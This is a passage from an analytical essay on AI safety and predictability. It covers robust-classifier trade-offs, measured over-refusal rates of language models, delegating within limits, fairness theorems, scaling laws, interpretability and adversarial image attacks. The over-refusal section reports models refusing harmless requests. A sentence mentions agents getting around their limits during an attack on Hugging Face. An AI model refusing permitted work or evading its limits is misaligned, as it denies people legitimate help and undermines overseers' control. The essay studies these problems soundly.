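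A later theorem, in Prach and Lampert's *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024), makes this less reassuring. They construct problems in which a perfectly robust classifier exists and an accurate one is easy to learn, but a robust one is nearly impossible to learn from the available data. The label is revealed by one tiny feature, which an adversary can erase. The large features also determine the label, but through an arbitrary rule that a learner can discover only case by case. With 1,000 training examples, their construction has 65,536 cases. The learner sees at most 1.5 per cent of them and must guess the rest, so its robust accuracy averages below 51 per cent. Real images are less arbitrary than this, and people recognise them easily, but Prach and Lampert found that more training data reliably increased robustness on real images too.

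Some of the remaining gap in robust accuracy may not be a failure of the classifier, because an attack can make the object in a picture unrecognisable. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 73.7 per cent and predicted that it would level off below 100 per cent. But people also failed to recognise many of the altered pictures that the best network got wrong.

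With present methods, making image models robust to attack lowers their accuracy on ordinary photographs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 robust models published between 2018 and 2024 with ordinary models of the same or a similar design. The robust models' accuracy on ordinary pictures was lower by an average of 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points, depending on the images and the attack. The gap to the best ordinary models has narrowed over the years but has not closed. On CIFAR-10, the most robust model scored 93.6 per cent on ordinary pictures and 75.3 per cent on attacked ones, while the best ordinary model scored 99.5 per cent on ordinary pictures.

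If the ordinary model gets every attacked picture wrong, the robust one makes fewer mistakes overall only when more than about 7 per cent of pictures are attacked. Few systems are attacked that often. A buyer might still want the robust model if the mistakes an attacker chooses are much worse than ordinary ones, as they could be at a border crossing.

### Refusing harmless requests

A language model that answers every request will help some people do harm, but refusing every request to prevent this would make it useless. Developers want something in between, and the usual complaint is over-refusal, which means declining a harmless request. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) gives an example. A user wrote that Judaism was his heritage and that he was proud to be Jewish, and Meta's Llama-3-8B declined to reply on the grounds that its response might seem discriminatory.

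The test covered 21 open-weight models, most of them several years old. How often a model refused harmless requests had almost no correlation (−0.03) with how often it complied with harmful ones. If each gain in safety required a fixed loss of usefulness, the models that refused more harmless requests would have complied with fewer harmful ones.

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered unsafely |
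|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

Qwen gave harmful answers less often than Llama and also refused fewer harmless requests, while Airavata did badly on both measures. There is still a trade-off within a single model, since making it more cautious usually makes it refuse more harmful and harmless requests alike. But models differ greatly in how well they distinguish the two, and a developer who improves this can reduce both errors at once. The figures for harmful answers are somewhat uncertain, because they varied a good deal depending on which AI model judged the answers.

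Newer models do better on everyday requests. Anthropic claims in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 that the model's over-refusal rate is among the lowest of any recent model, and that it cooperates with misuse less than any other model the company tested. Anthropic is describing its own product, but outside testers agree at least that the older tests have become too easy. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), six recent models refused between 3 and 10 per cent of a set of 100 harmless requests.

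The same tests also show that some refusals no longer come from the model. Opus 5 runs behind a classifier, a separate program that can block a request. On a harder set of harmless requests, the classifier blocked 17.4 per cent and the model itself refused another 6.2 per cent, so the classifier accounted for nearly three quarters of the refusals. The user gets no answer in either case, so someone who looked only at the model's own replies would think refusals of harmless requests had fallen much further than they have.

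In specialised fields, some models still refuse many benign requests. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models 141 requests about protein design, in sets of three that differed only in the target. One request might ask for a protein that binds to an ordinary human protein, while another in the set asks for one that binds to a bacterial toxin on the US government's list of dangerous agents. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1 to 94.6 per cent. According to the leaderboard maintained by the researchers' company, Applied Scientific Intelligence, xAI's Grok 4.20 refused 82 per cent of the riskiest requests and 3 per cent of the benign ones, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused all of the riskiest and 32 per cent of the benign.

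Newer models were not always better at refusing risky requests while answering harmless ones. Weidener and colleagues score each model by how much more often it refuses the riskiest requests than the benign ones. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65 per cent lower than its predecessors, with no improvement in detecting the risky requests. Anthropic reported that on cybersecurity tasks, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones.

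Over-refusal is therefore a measured cost. Training has reduced it for ordinary conversation but much less consistently for biology and cybersecurity, where a mistake in the other direction could be catastrophic. Part of the conflict would remain even with a perfect classifier. A protein that binds to a toxin could be the start of a treatment, and the same request may come from a doctor or from someone with worse plans. No amount of skill at reading the request will separate them if the words are identical. Whoever sets the threshold is deciding how much inconvenience to impose on biologists to protect everyone else. (Weidener and colleagues work for a company in the field, so they probably feel the inconvenience more than most.)

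### Does intelligence need freedom?

Zhang sees a deeper conflict than either of these. In a remark translated in *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, he says that machines cannot become intelligent if they completely obey human control, and that people need to give them "a certain degree of freedom and initiative".

Something like this is true almost by definition. If the manager dictates every query her agent runs, the intelligence in the work is hers, and she might as well do it herself. An agent is useful because it makes choices she hasn't made. This conflicts with steering, in the sense used in the earlier discussion of controllability. But an intelligent agent need not be free to ignore an order to stop, just as an employee can use a great deal of initiative and still go home when the office closes.

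People commonly deal with the conflict by delegating within limits. Suppose A is the set of everything the agent could do and P is the smaller set of things it may do. The agent chooses freely within P. If V(a) is the value of action a, then

$$\max_{a\in P}V(a)\le \max_{a\in A}V(a)$$

Limits can thus never make the best available action better, a simple theorem that supports Zhang's position. But they don't make it worse when the best action is already in P. The manager gives up very little if she forbids permanent deletion and lets the agent decide how to find the old records, in what order to check them and what to do about duplicates. She can lose more in cases she did not foresee. If the agent detects at three in the morning that somebody is stealing the database, and it has no permission to take the database offline, it can only send her a message.

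The inequality also assumes the agent picks the action best for her. If it might pick a bad one, limiting its choices can leave her better off, which is why she wants limits.

How large P should be depends on what surrounds the agent. Bosch and colleagues propose that an agent's authority should match the organisation's means of checking and containing it. Too much authority creates needless risk, and too little creates needless friction. One interviewee called generative AI "a genius junior engineer" whose work needed constant validation. Another, whose customer wanted to run an underwater vehicle autonomously at the press of a button, planned to divide the task into 250 parts that engineers could test. These are sensible ways to increase a machine's freedom gradually. But the proposal comes from eighteen interviews, and Bosch and colleagues offer it as a hypothesis for others to test.

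Delegation answers Zhang only while the limits hold. A more capable agent can find more actions that its limits allow but nobody wanted, or find ways around the limits, as OpenAI's agents did in the attack on Hugging Face. It also produces work faster than people can review it. So the tension comes partly from definitions and partly from a drawback of current containment methods, and that drawback may grow with intelligence even though intelligence and limits are compatible.

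### Control by whom?

Suppose instead that the manager remembered that some of the old records were evidence in a lawsuit, and wanted them gone. An agent that deletes them at her command, reports what it has done and stops whenever she tells it to is controllable in every sense that matters to her, but it has helped her destroy evidence.

An agent that refused would be less controllable for her and safer for the other side in the lawsuit. A definition of "controllable" has to specify who has control. The one used here specifies authorised people, which includes her even if she is dishonest.

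Several parties usually have some control over the same system. The developer trains it, a company deploys it with its own instructions, a user types requests, and a government may regulate all three. When the system refuses a request, the developer is exercising control over the user. According to Anthropic's system card, the company lets anyone use Opus 5 to look for weaknesses in a program's source code, but not in compiled programs, where such searches are more often preparation for an attack. For testing, the company also has a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, which follows requests that the public version refuses.

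Users have the most control over a model when its developer publishes the weights. They can inspect the model, run it without depending on a foreign supplier, and train away its refusals. Publishing the weights makes the model more controllable (*kekong*) in the industrial sense, but may make it less controllable in the safety sense.

Zhang's remedies for deliberate misuse are law and public opinion, which suit this problem better than a technical theory would. The conflict is over whose interests count and who has the power to decide that. A theory that predicted exactly how a system would respond to every instruction could help a thief choose his instructions more carefully. The persistence argument is about systems that do what nobody intended, so it mostly doesn't apply to a system that does exactly what a bad person intended.

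### Two meanings of fair

The clearest theorem about these conflicts concerns fairness. Suppose a bank uses a tool to flag loan applicants who will probably not repay. The bank might promise that the same share of flagged people in every group will turn out not to repay, which is a simple form of *calibration*. It might also promise equal error rates, meaning that the tool catches the same share of future defaulters in every group and wrongly flags the same share of people who would have repaid.

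Suppose 500 of 1,000 applicants in group A would default, and 200 of 1,000 in group B. In both groups, the tool flags 80 per cent of those who would default, and 80 per cent of the people it flags would default.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 500 | 200 |
| Defaulters flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Everyone flagged | 500 | 200 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Would repay | 500 | 800 |
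| Share of repayers wrongly flagged | 20% | 5% |

A reliable applicant in group A is four times as likely to be flagged as one in group B, although the tool treats a flag identically in both groups. The general relation is

$$\text{false alarm rate}=\frac{b}{1-b}\times\frac{1-v}{v}\times c$$

where b is the group's base rate, v is the share of flagged people who default, and c is the share of defaulters whom the tool catches. If v and c are the same in both groups and b is not, the false alarm rates have to differ. The exceptions are a tool that never raises a false alarm (v = 1) and trivial ones such as a tool that flags nobody.

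Better engineering can shrink the difference by bringing v closer to 1, but it can't remove the conflict while any false alarms remain. The theorem doesn't determine which promise the bank should break. A lender cares most about how reliably a flag predicts default, while an applicant who would have repaid cares about her chance of being refused. People also dispute whether the base rates reflect past discrimination. Choosing between the two promises is a decision about whose interests count, and a theory of deep learning would not make it easier.

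### The AI-45° Law

Developers also have to divide their effort between making systems more capable and making them safer. Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, proposed a rule for this in July 2024, which he calls the AI-45° Law. As Yang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards AI-45° Law*, set it out, one draws a graph with capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis. The two should improve at the same rate, which gives a line at 45 degrees. (This is Chao Yang of the Shanghai laboratory, not the Yang who measured image classes.)

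"Red lines", such as autonomous replication and help with building weapons, lie far below the 45° line, where systems are very capable but not very safe. "Yellow lines" come before them and mark levels of capability beyond which a system needs stricter testing. According to Xinhua Silk Road's *"AI-45° Law" balances safety, performance for sustainable global AI development* (2025), an admiring account from China's state news agency, development may drift to either side of the 45° line for a while but should not stay there. Staying above it would also be a fault because it would hold back industry.

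The law is a recommendation, despite its name, and it is hard to follow because neither axis has a unit. Suppose a model's time horizon grows from 1 hour to 16 while its failure rate falls from 1 per cent to 0.25 per cent. The angle for this model depends on the units chosen. Counting doublings of the time horizon and halvings of the failure rate gives four and two, an angle of about 27 degrees. Plotting hours against percentage points gives 15 and 0.75, or about 3 degrees. A developer could also get 45 degrees by counting each doubling of the time horizon and each 29 per cent fall in the failure rate as one step, which gives four steps on each axis.

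One choice of scale does give the angle a meaning. The horizontal axis shows how many times n, the number of new kinds of situation, has doubled, and the vertical axis shows how many times p, the failure rate in them, has halved. Along a 45-degree line, n × p stays constant, and so does the number of new kinds of failure, which is the quantity the persistence argument relied on. This version sets a definite requirement, but it replaces capability with exposure, and measuring p involves all the difficulties of testing. It also ignores severity. If more capable systems fail in more damaging ways, safety has to rise more steeply than 45 degrees to keep total harm constant.

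Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI, has called for as much investment in responding to risks as in development, though he doubts that anyone will achieve it. He sees no contradiction between the two aims, arguing that the answer to a spear that is too sharp is a stronger shield rather than a blunter spear. However, equal spending may not produce equal progress, and the two budgets are hard to separate. Training an agent to notice its own mistakes makes it both safer and more capable, so a company could count the same work as spending on either safety or development.

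The Logogram essay credits Zhou with supporting one of the largest groups of safety researchers in China, but describes the roadmap accompanying his law as thin. Two of the techniques the roadmap lists, understanding a network's inner mechanisms and supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, are goals researchers have not yet reached.

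## What the theory of deep learning can predict

Researchers do not yet understand how large networks work inside, but they can predict some things about a network before they train it. This bears on the first two steps of the persistence argument, that a system's behaviour comes from training and that no theory predicts that behaviour in untested conditions. Theory can predict some behaviours better than others.

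### Three assumptions about the data

Zhang and colleagues write that the learning theory behind the second generation of AI has a solid mathematical foundation. As the number of examples grows, the function f* that training picks from the family F converges on the true function, provided that three assumptions hold:

1. The developer chooses the loss function and the family F independently of the data.
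2. The number of examples is unlimited.
3. The examples are complete and free of noise.

Developers often break the first assumption by trying several networks on the same benchmark and keeping the best. This makes the chosen network look better than it is, but they can measure by how much with a fresh set of test examples. Nobody has unlimited examples either, though developers who train a language model on trillions of words come fairly close.

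Zhang and colleagues mostly blame the third assumption. Real measurements are always incomplete and noisy, so the choice of network matters a lot. If the network is too simple, it misses the pattern in the data, and if it is too complex, it *overfits*, meaning that it also learns chance features of the training examples. Developers can reduce overfitting, but a network trained on poor data will still do much worse on new cases.

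Gaps in the training data are a bigger problem than random errors in the labels. If a tenth of the labels are wrong at random, the correct labels will usually outweigh them once there are enough examples. But adding more examples of the same kind does not fill the gaps. Suppose a hospital trains a network to spot a lung disease, and all its pictures of the disease come from one scanner. The network may learn to recognise the scanner instead of the disease, and more pictures from the same hospital would not correct this.

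Convergence also says nothing about how many examples are enough. For that, theorists use generalisation bounds.

### Generalisation bounds

A generalisation bound limits how much worse a model can do on new examples than on its training examples, if both come from the same source. Take a single function that somebody chose before seeing any data. The probability that n independent examples make its error rate look better than it is by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²). Training, however, chooses a function after seeing the data, and it may choose one that was merely lucky. If the family contains |F| functions, the probability that any of them was that lucky is at most |F| times as large. Setting this probability equal to d and solving for ε gives the classical bound, which holds with probability 1 − d:

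$$\text{true error}-\text{training error}\le\sqrt{\frac{\ln|F|+\ln(1/d)}{2n}}$$

With 1,000 functions, 10,000 examples and d = 0.05, the gap is at most 2.2 percentage points, which is a useful result. A network with a billion 16-bit weights can represent up to 2^(16 billion) functions, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 11 billion. With a million examples, the bound is about 74. Theorists call this bound vacuous because the gap between two error rates can't exceed 1 anyway, so the bound gives no information about the gap.

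A cleverer count of the functions would not help, and Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed why in *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2017). They trained standard image networks on the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR-10 after replacing every label with a random one. The networks still learned to give the assigned label for every training picture. On new pictures they did no better than guessing, which is wrong 90 per cent of the time with ten classes. The same networks got most new pictures right when trained on the true labels.

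A bound that depends only on the family F and the number of examples is the same for true and random labels. It must allow for the gap of about 0.9 that occurs with random labels, so it is useless for the network that learned from true ones. A better bound has to depend on which function the training found.

Later bounds do this by measuring how much the trained model can be compressed. Before seeing the data, the theorist fixes a way of describing functions in bits and gives more of the permitted failure probability d to functions with shorter descriptions. If the trained model's description is L bits long, L × ln 2 replaces ln|F| in the formula. A network that has learned a pattern should have a shorter description than one that has memorised random labels, because random labels cannot be compressed.

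In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023), Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues obtained the first useful bounds for language models in this way. They counted each document as one example because the words within a document are not independent. A modern language model has hundreds of times more weights than training documents, so they had to compress their models severely, and the compressed models wrote ungrammatical text.

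A year later, *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to count every token (a word or part of a word) as a data point. It used 1.2 trillion tokens and models whose weights other researchers had rounded to 2 bits. For Meta's LLaMA2-7B, which has 7 billion weights, it showed that the model's first choice of next token is wrong at most 47.5 per cent of the time. Random guessing would be wrong 99.99 per cent of the time. The bound for the 70-billion-weight version was worse, at 58.3 per cent, although that model predicts text better. In the formula, model size adds about 20 percentage points to the larger model's bound and about 6 to the smaller model's.

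The guarantee applies only to passages already in the data, which excludes most of what people type into a chatbot. If the source of each passage wrote the next token again, the bound would limit the model's average error over all these new tokens. Lotfi and colleagues reply that the quantity they bound is still informative. Across GPT-2 models of different sizes, an estimate of it had a 97.9 per cent correlation with accuracy on other tasks. This is good evidence that average skill carries over to new text, but it isn't part of the proof. The bounds were also looser for the versions of LLaMA2 trained for conversation, which most people would use.

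Other researchers bound the loss instead of the error rate, usually measuring it in nats. A loss of x nats means that the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about e^(−x), so 2 nats corresponds to 14 per cent. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a model with a training loss of about 2 nats and shows that its loss on new text is at most about 1.8 nats higher. The guaranteed loss of 3.8 nats corresponds to a probability of about 2 per cent. That is about a thousand times the probability from guessing at random among 50,000 tokens, but far below what such models achieve in practice, where the difference between the two losses is usually tiny.

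*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) gives the tightest generalization bounds so far for models with a billion weights. In its method, a student network writes sample texts, and a teacher network trained on real data picks which ones the student learns from. Anyone with the list of picks can rebuild the student, so the list serves as a description of it. Each pick takes few bits to record when student and teacher nearly agree. For models with about 20 training tokens per weight, the description takes about one bit per weight, and this figure falls as the models grow. If the trend continues, the bound on the generalization gap will shrink towards zero.

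This progress shows that large networks can be simpler than their number of weights suggests. But the guarantee applies to the student, an approximate copy of the model the developer trained, and it still concerns an average over all tokens. A developer can therefore prove that her model predicts ordinary text well without learning anything about how it will respond to a particular dangerous request.

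### Scaling laws

Scaling laws predict the loss of a model that nobody has built yet. Finzi and colleagues give the standard formula:

$$R(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can know exactly what a writer will put next. The second term is the loss added by the network's finite size, and the third is the loss added by the finite amount of data. Developers train a series of small models, use the results to estimate the five constants, and then predict the loss of a much larger model. If α were 0.3, halving the second term would take a network about ten times as large.

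The formula also helps developers divide a training budget between network size and data. Training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so on a fixed budget, a larger network must be trained on less data. The best split is about 20 tokens per weight. Companies use such forecasts to plan training runs and to notice early when one is going wrong, according to *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026), which argues that researchers should study how models change during training.

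Scaling laws are a clear exception to the claim that nobody can predict how an untested system will perform, but they are a limited kind of theory. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) reports that no existing framework can reliably predict the exponents in these laws from the data and the design of the network. It compares scaling laws to laws such as Kepler's, which describe a regularity that scientists explained only later. Without an explanation for a fitted curve, there is less reason to trust it when the data or the training method changes.

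The loss is also an average over all the tokens in the test text. Suppose that one token in 100,000 concerns how to make nerve gas. If a larger model's loss on those tokens falls from 5 nats to 1, it has learned a great deal about nerve gas, but its overall loss falls by only 0.00004 nats. Forecasters could predict the overall loss almost exactly and still miss this change.

### Abilities that appear suddenly

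*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jason Wei and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On tasks such as multi-digit arithmetic, models scored close to zero until they reached a certain size, beyond which scores rose steeply. Extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted the rise. If dangerous abilities appear in the same way, developers cannot foresee them by testing smaller models.

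Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most of the jumps came from how researchers marked the answers. Suppose a sum has a ten-digit answer, a model gets each digit right with probability p, and the marker gives credit only if all ten are right. If errors are independent, the average score is p^10.

| Accuracy on each digit | Whole answers correct |
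|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Raising per-digit accuracy from 50 to 70 per cent barely changes the right-hand column, but a further 20 points looks like a breakthrough. When Schaeffer and colleagues scored arithmetic answers by how close they were to the correct ones, the models improved smoothly with size.

They are right that the score can jump without a sudden change in the network. But for many purposes the right-hand column matters more. A cyberattack that fails at the last of ten steps does no damage, so a model can go from harmless to dangerous quite quickly while its skill at each step rises slowly. Their result suggests a way to predict this, by measuring success at each step and calculating the chance of completing them all. Biderman and colleagues note that researchers have had some success in predicting benchmark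 scores as well as loss.

The network itself can also change suddenly during training, so not every jump comes from the marking. Biderman and colleagues describe work showing that induction heads, which are parts of a language model that continue a pattern from earlier in the text, form abruptly. In another study, the curve of average loss was smooth, but separating the loss by type of example revealed breakthroughs in particular skills. Both findings concern changes within one training run, not differences between small and large models.

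Even the best of these forecasts requires someone to choose an ability and measure it. Safety researchers can do this for abilities they already worry about, such as cyberattacks or weapons chemistry, but they have no measurements to extrapolate for a fault that nobody has thought of.

### Learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues want a theory, which they call *learning mechanics*, that starts from the training process and explains regularities like these. In physics, mechanics describes how forces move objects through space. Training moves a network through a space with one dimension for each weight, and gradients act as the forces. Researchers know the equations of this motion exactly and can record every weight at every step, so Simon and colleagues say the main obstacle "is not opacity, but complexity". They want to predict summary quantities such as the loss without following billions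 of individual weights, much as physicists predict the pressure of a gas without following its molecules.

Some simple networks can already be solved exactly. The smallest interesting case has two weights, a and b, and multiplies its input x by both. Suppose it should learn to multiply x by s. Its output strength is u = ab, and the loss is ½(s − u)². If the weights start out equal and training takes very small steps, then

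$$\frac{du}{dt}=2u(s-u)$$

While u is small, it grows slowly because its growth rate is proportional to u. It then rises steeply and levels off at s. Starting from u = 0.001, it reaches half of s after 1.9 units of time if s is 2, after 3.5 if s is 1, and after 6.2 if s is 0.5. Under certain assumptions, a larger network of this type learns many patterns in the same way, the strongest first, each with its own delay and sudden rise. So if a network is simple enough, theory can predict that an ability will appear suddenly, and when. Real networks also tend to learn simpler patterns first, but nobody has an equation that predicts when a language model will learn a particular skill, such as picking locks.

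Theorists can also simplify a network by imagining that its layers are infinitely wide, as physicists derive the ideal gas law by imagining infinitely many particles. The network's behavior then depends on how strongly the last layer scales the output. In the "lazy" case, each weight barely changes during training, and theorists can accurately predict the network's average error on new data. But a lazy network never develops new internal features as real networks do, so lazy theory tends to overestimate how much data a real network needs. The "rich" case, in which the features do change, is more realistic but much harder to solve.

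Experiments have revealed other regularities. One concerns a network's *sharpness*, which measures how strongly the loss curves around the current weights. If the loss is a parabola with sharpness h, a training step of size η multiplies the distance from the minimum by (1 − ηh). The distance shrinks only if h is less than 2/η. If h is larger, the weights swing back and forth more and more widely. In experiments that used all the data at each step, sharpness rose to about 2/η, which is 200 for a step size of 0.01, and then stayed near that value. Theorists can now explain why sharpness stops rising there, but not yet why it rises.

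The theory's most practical success is predicting how the settings that developers choose before training, such as the step size, should change as a network gets wider. Developers used to retune these settings for each size of network. Now they can find good settings on a small model and use them on a large one.

Finally, Simon and colleagues point to behaviour that very different networks share. Image generators with different designs produce nearly identical pictures when they start from the same random noise. If networks converge in this way, one theory might cover many of them. It is less certain how similar their inner workings are, because the answer depends on how researchers measure similarity.

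These results show that theory can predict some things about trained networks. However, none of them lets us predict whether an agent will delete evidence or invent a school song. Simon and colleagues say that the field favours accurate predictions of the average case over bounds on the worst case, but safety often depends on the worst case.

The paper makes modest claims about safety. It argues that governments will find it hard to regulate a technology that nobody can describe clearly, and that a theory could identify the quantities that matter for reliability, oversight and control. Another hope is that the theory will give the study of trained networks' inner workings a firmer basis. The paper also argues that to oversee AI systems, people will need a theory they can read, even if AI helps to find it. These claims are plausible, but the paper gives no example of a safety failure that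 learning mechanics has predicted or prevented.

Simon and colleagues also answer the objection that decades of work have produced no such theory. They say that deep learning's successes are recent, that many more researchers now work on it, and that other sciences took decades too, noting that steam engines came before thermodynamics. They accept that working up to a theory of language models will take considerable time. They list ten open problems that they expect the field to solve in the next decade, including how to predict the exponents in scaling laws and why some training algorithms work better than others, but predicting a particular harmful behaviour is not among them. Even if their optimism is justified, the theory described in the persistence argument would probably arrive later than theirs.

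### From predicting training to designing it

Biderman and colleagues think the field is still far from a scientific theory of AI, and they want researchers to focus more directly on the behaviour that worries people. The full title of their paper criticises the habit of "fixing it in post", a film-making phrase for leaving mistakes on set to be corrected in the edit. When a model behaves badly, developers usually ask how to train the behaviour away, and seldom why the model developed it.

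One proposal is to judge progress by three abilities, each harder than the one before. Researchers should be able to predict a property of a model before its training ends, then to change course during training if the predicted result is bad, and eventually to design a training process that reliably produces the properties they want. They can already predict a model's loss before training ends, but they mostly can't yet predict its capabilities, biases or safety.

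In one of their examples, a developer wants an image generator to draw women in each profession as often as women really work in it. She has to decide what share of the training pictures should show women. Using the real share doesn't work, and no known training method gives the result she wants. This illustrates the first step of the persistence argument, because she controls the data completely and can state the behaviour she wants in one number, but she cannot calculate what data would produce it.

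Research on memorisation has got further. Language models sometimes repeat passages of their training text word for word, which is a risk if the text is private. Researchers predicted that a model would be more likely to memorise text that appeared late in training. The first experiments found no such effect, but later ones with better methods confirmed it. It would be more useful to predict which passages a large model will memorise. Researchers tried to do this with smaller models and with partly trained versions of the large one. The partly trained versions gave better predictions, but neither method was good enough.

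Biderman and colleagues regard short-term repairs as often necessary while the theory is being developed, and they expect the theory to be approximate and to cover one area at a time. They differ from Simon and colleagues mainly in what they want first, because they would value a rough rule that predicts bias more than an exact equation for a simple network.

### Is such a theory possible?

In the single-author draft *AI and World Models*, Worden (2026) argues that nobody will ever have a usable theory of a large neural network. He says engineers can trust a device after a limited number of tests because the tests support a simple theory that covers all the other cases. A theory of a neural network, in his view, would be a list of billions of weights. Getting a prediction from the list would require running the network on the specific input, so the list could not show that anything holds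 for inputs in general.

Worden gives the example of a program that multiplies whole numbers by looking up the answers in a huge table of unknown origin. If the program passes 120 tests, he argues, this shows only that it works for those 120 cases, and any other entry might be wrong. People trust a pocket calculator because they know how it multiplies.

This underrates testing. If the testers chose the 120 cases at random, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 2.5 per cent on the share of wrong entries, weighted by how often the testers would pick each entry. This bound requires no theory of the table. Worden is right that the tests cannot show that every entry is correct.

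A trained network also has structure that a table of unrelated facts lacks, as the compression results show. Qiu and colleagues found that the larger of two networks with the same loss can have the shorter description, which would be strange if each extra weight simply added a line to the table. A complex system can still have a simple theory. The gas law predicts the pressure in a room very well, even though a complete list of the room's molecules would be far longer than any list of weights.

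However, the comparison with gases also shows what is right in Worden's argument. The gas law does not predict where one particular molecule will be. Whether a certain instruction will lead a certain agent to wipe a database may be more like a question about one molecule than a question about pressure. If so, learning mechanics could succeed on its own terms and still leave people unable to predict the failures they fear most. Nobody knows which kinds of dangerous behaviour depend on summary quantities and which depend on details. Worden does not show that the theory is impossible, but neither have its supporters shown that it will cover safety. (His own remedy is to surround the network with a separate system that engineers can prove safe.)

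### Looking inside a trained network

Researchers can also learn about a trained model by examining it, without a theory of training, just as a surgeon can know a lot about the heart without being able to derive it from the motion of atoms. In *mechanistic interpretability*, researchers look for the parts of a network that produce a given behaviour and try to work out what each part does. Simon and colleagues compare this work to biology, and learning mechanics to physics.

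In an early example, Zhang and colleagues describe an image network that recognised birds. One of its units responded most strongly to a small detail of a bird's head, which the network used as its main evidence. Doctored pictures of people, beer bottles and horses that contained a similar detail activated the same unit, and the network labelled them as birds. Someone who knew what the unit did could have predicted these mistakes, but the network's accuracy on ordinary pictures would not have revealed them.

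In a 2025 study that Biderman and colleagues discuss, researchers trained hundreds of small models and examined their attention patterns, which show how much weight a model gives to each part of its input. Certain patterns were correlated with particular behaviors on inputs unlike the training data. An inspector could therefore get some idea of how one of these models would handle unfamiliar inputs by examining its inner workings. The persistence argument includes the claim that predictions of this kind are missing. But the researchers needed hundreds of small models to find the connection, and a company that has trained one enormous model cannot train hundreds more to do the same.

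Interpretability researchers also have trouble telling real mechanisms from imaginary ones. The sparse autoencoder, a popular tool for finding features inside a network, finds plausible-looking features even in an untrained network with random weights. It can also find different features in the same network when run from different random starting points. Units that seem to stand for a simple idea in one set of texts may not do so in another. Biderman and colleagues therefore recommend testing an explanation on unfamiliar inputs, to see whether it predicts when the model will fail. An explanation checked only on familiar inputs may not hold on unfamiliar ones, where researchers need it.

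Interpretability can partly replace a predictive theory, but only for one model at a time and only for the mechanisms that researchers have found. Finding a mechanism for deceiving users is important, but if researchers find none, the model may still contain one in a form they did not recognise. They also have to look again after an update.

Step two of the persistence argument is too strong if it means that theory predicts nothing about untested systems. But theory does not predict most of the specific failures that matter for safety, as the right-hand column below shows, so step two holds for those failures.

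| Source of knowledge | What it can predict | Safety question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang's three assumptions | Training finds the true function if the data are unlimited, complete and noiseless | What will the model do with inputs that the data left out? |
| Generalisation bounds | A limit on average error for new data from the same source | How bad is the worst case, and what happens with new kinds of request? |
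| Scaling laws | The average loss of a larger model | Which abilities and faults will the larger model have? |
| Step-by-step measures of ability | When a model will probably manage a task that somebody already measures | Which dangerous abilities is nobody measuring? |
| Learning mechanics | The order and speed of learning in simple networks, and good settings for large ones | What will a particular language model do when it has the chance to cause harm? |
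| Training dynamics | Some effects of the order of the data on what a model memorises | Which training process would reliably produce a safe model? |
| Interpretability | Some behaviour of a model that researchers have examined | Does the model contain a harmful mechanism that they have missed? |

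## Failures that returned after repair

When theory cannot predict a failure, developers usually have to wait for it to appear and then repair it. The third step of the persistence argument is that people can rely on such repairs only for the failures they have checked. The fourth is that systems keep meeting new conditions as their capability, autonomy and use grow. Researchers have tracked false answers and failures caused by deliberately altered inputs for years. They have a shorter record of a third kind of failure, in which training a model on a narrow task changes its behaviour on unrelated ones. Repairs have worked much better for some failures than for others.

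### Pictures that fool a network

In the paper by Zhang and colleagues, a network called Inception v3 recognised the Alps in a photograph with 94.39 per cent confidence. After the researchers added a pattern too faint for people to see, the network labelled the picture "dog" with 99.99 per cent confidence.

They found the pattern by running the idea of training in reverse. Training keeps the pictures fixed and changes the weights to lower the loss. An attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the picture to raise it. If x_t is the picture after t steps, y is the correct label and α is a very small number, the basic step is

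$$x_{t+1}=x_t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, l(f_\theta(x_t),y)\big)$$

A picture is a long list of brightness values. The gradient ∇_x l shows how a small increase in each value would affect the loss. The attacker keeps only the sign, so each value moves by the same tiny amount in the direction that increases the loss. Zhang and colleagues took ten such steps, using a version that also accounts for the directions of earlier steps.

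Such small changes have a large effect because there are so many of them. Inception v3 normally reads about 268,000 values per picture. A much simpler classifier could multiply each of these values by either 0.01 or −0.01 and add up the results. If an attacker moved every value by 0.01 in the harmful direction, the total would change by about 27. If random noise moved every value up or down by 0.01, most of the changes would cancel out and the total would typically change by about 0.05. Testing this classifier on noisy pictures would therefore not reveal the weakness.

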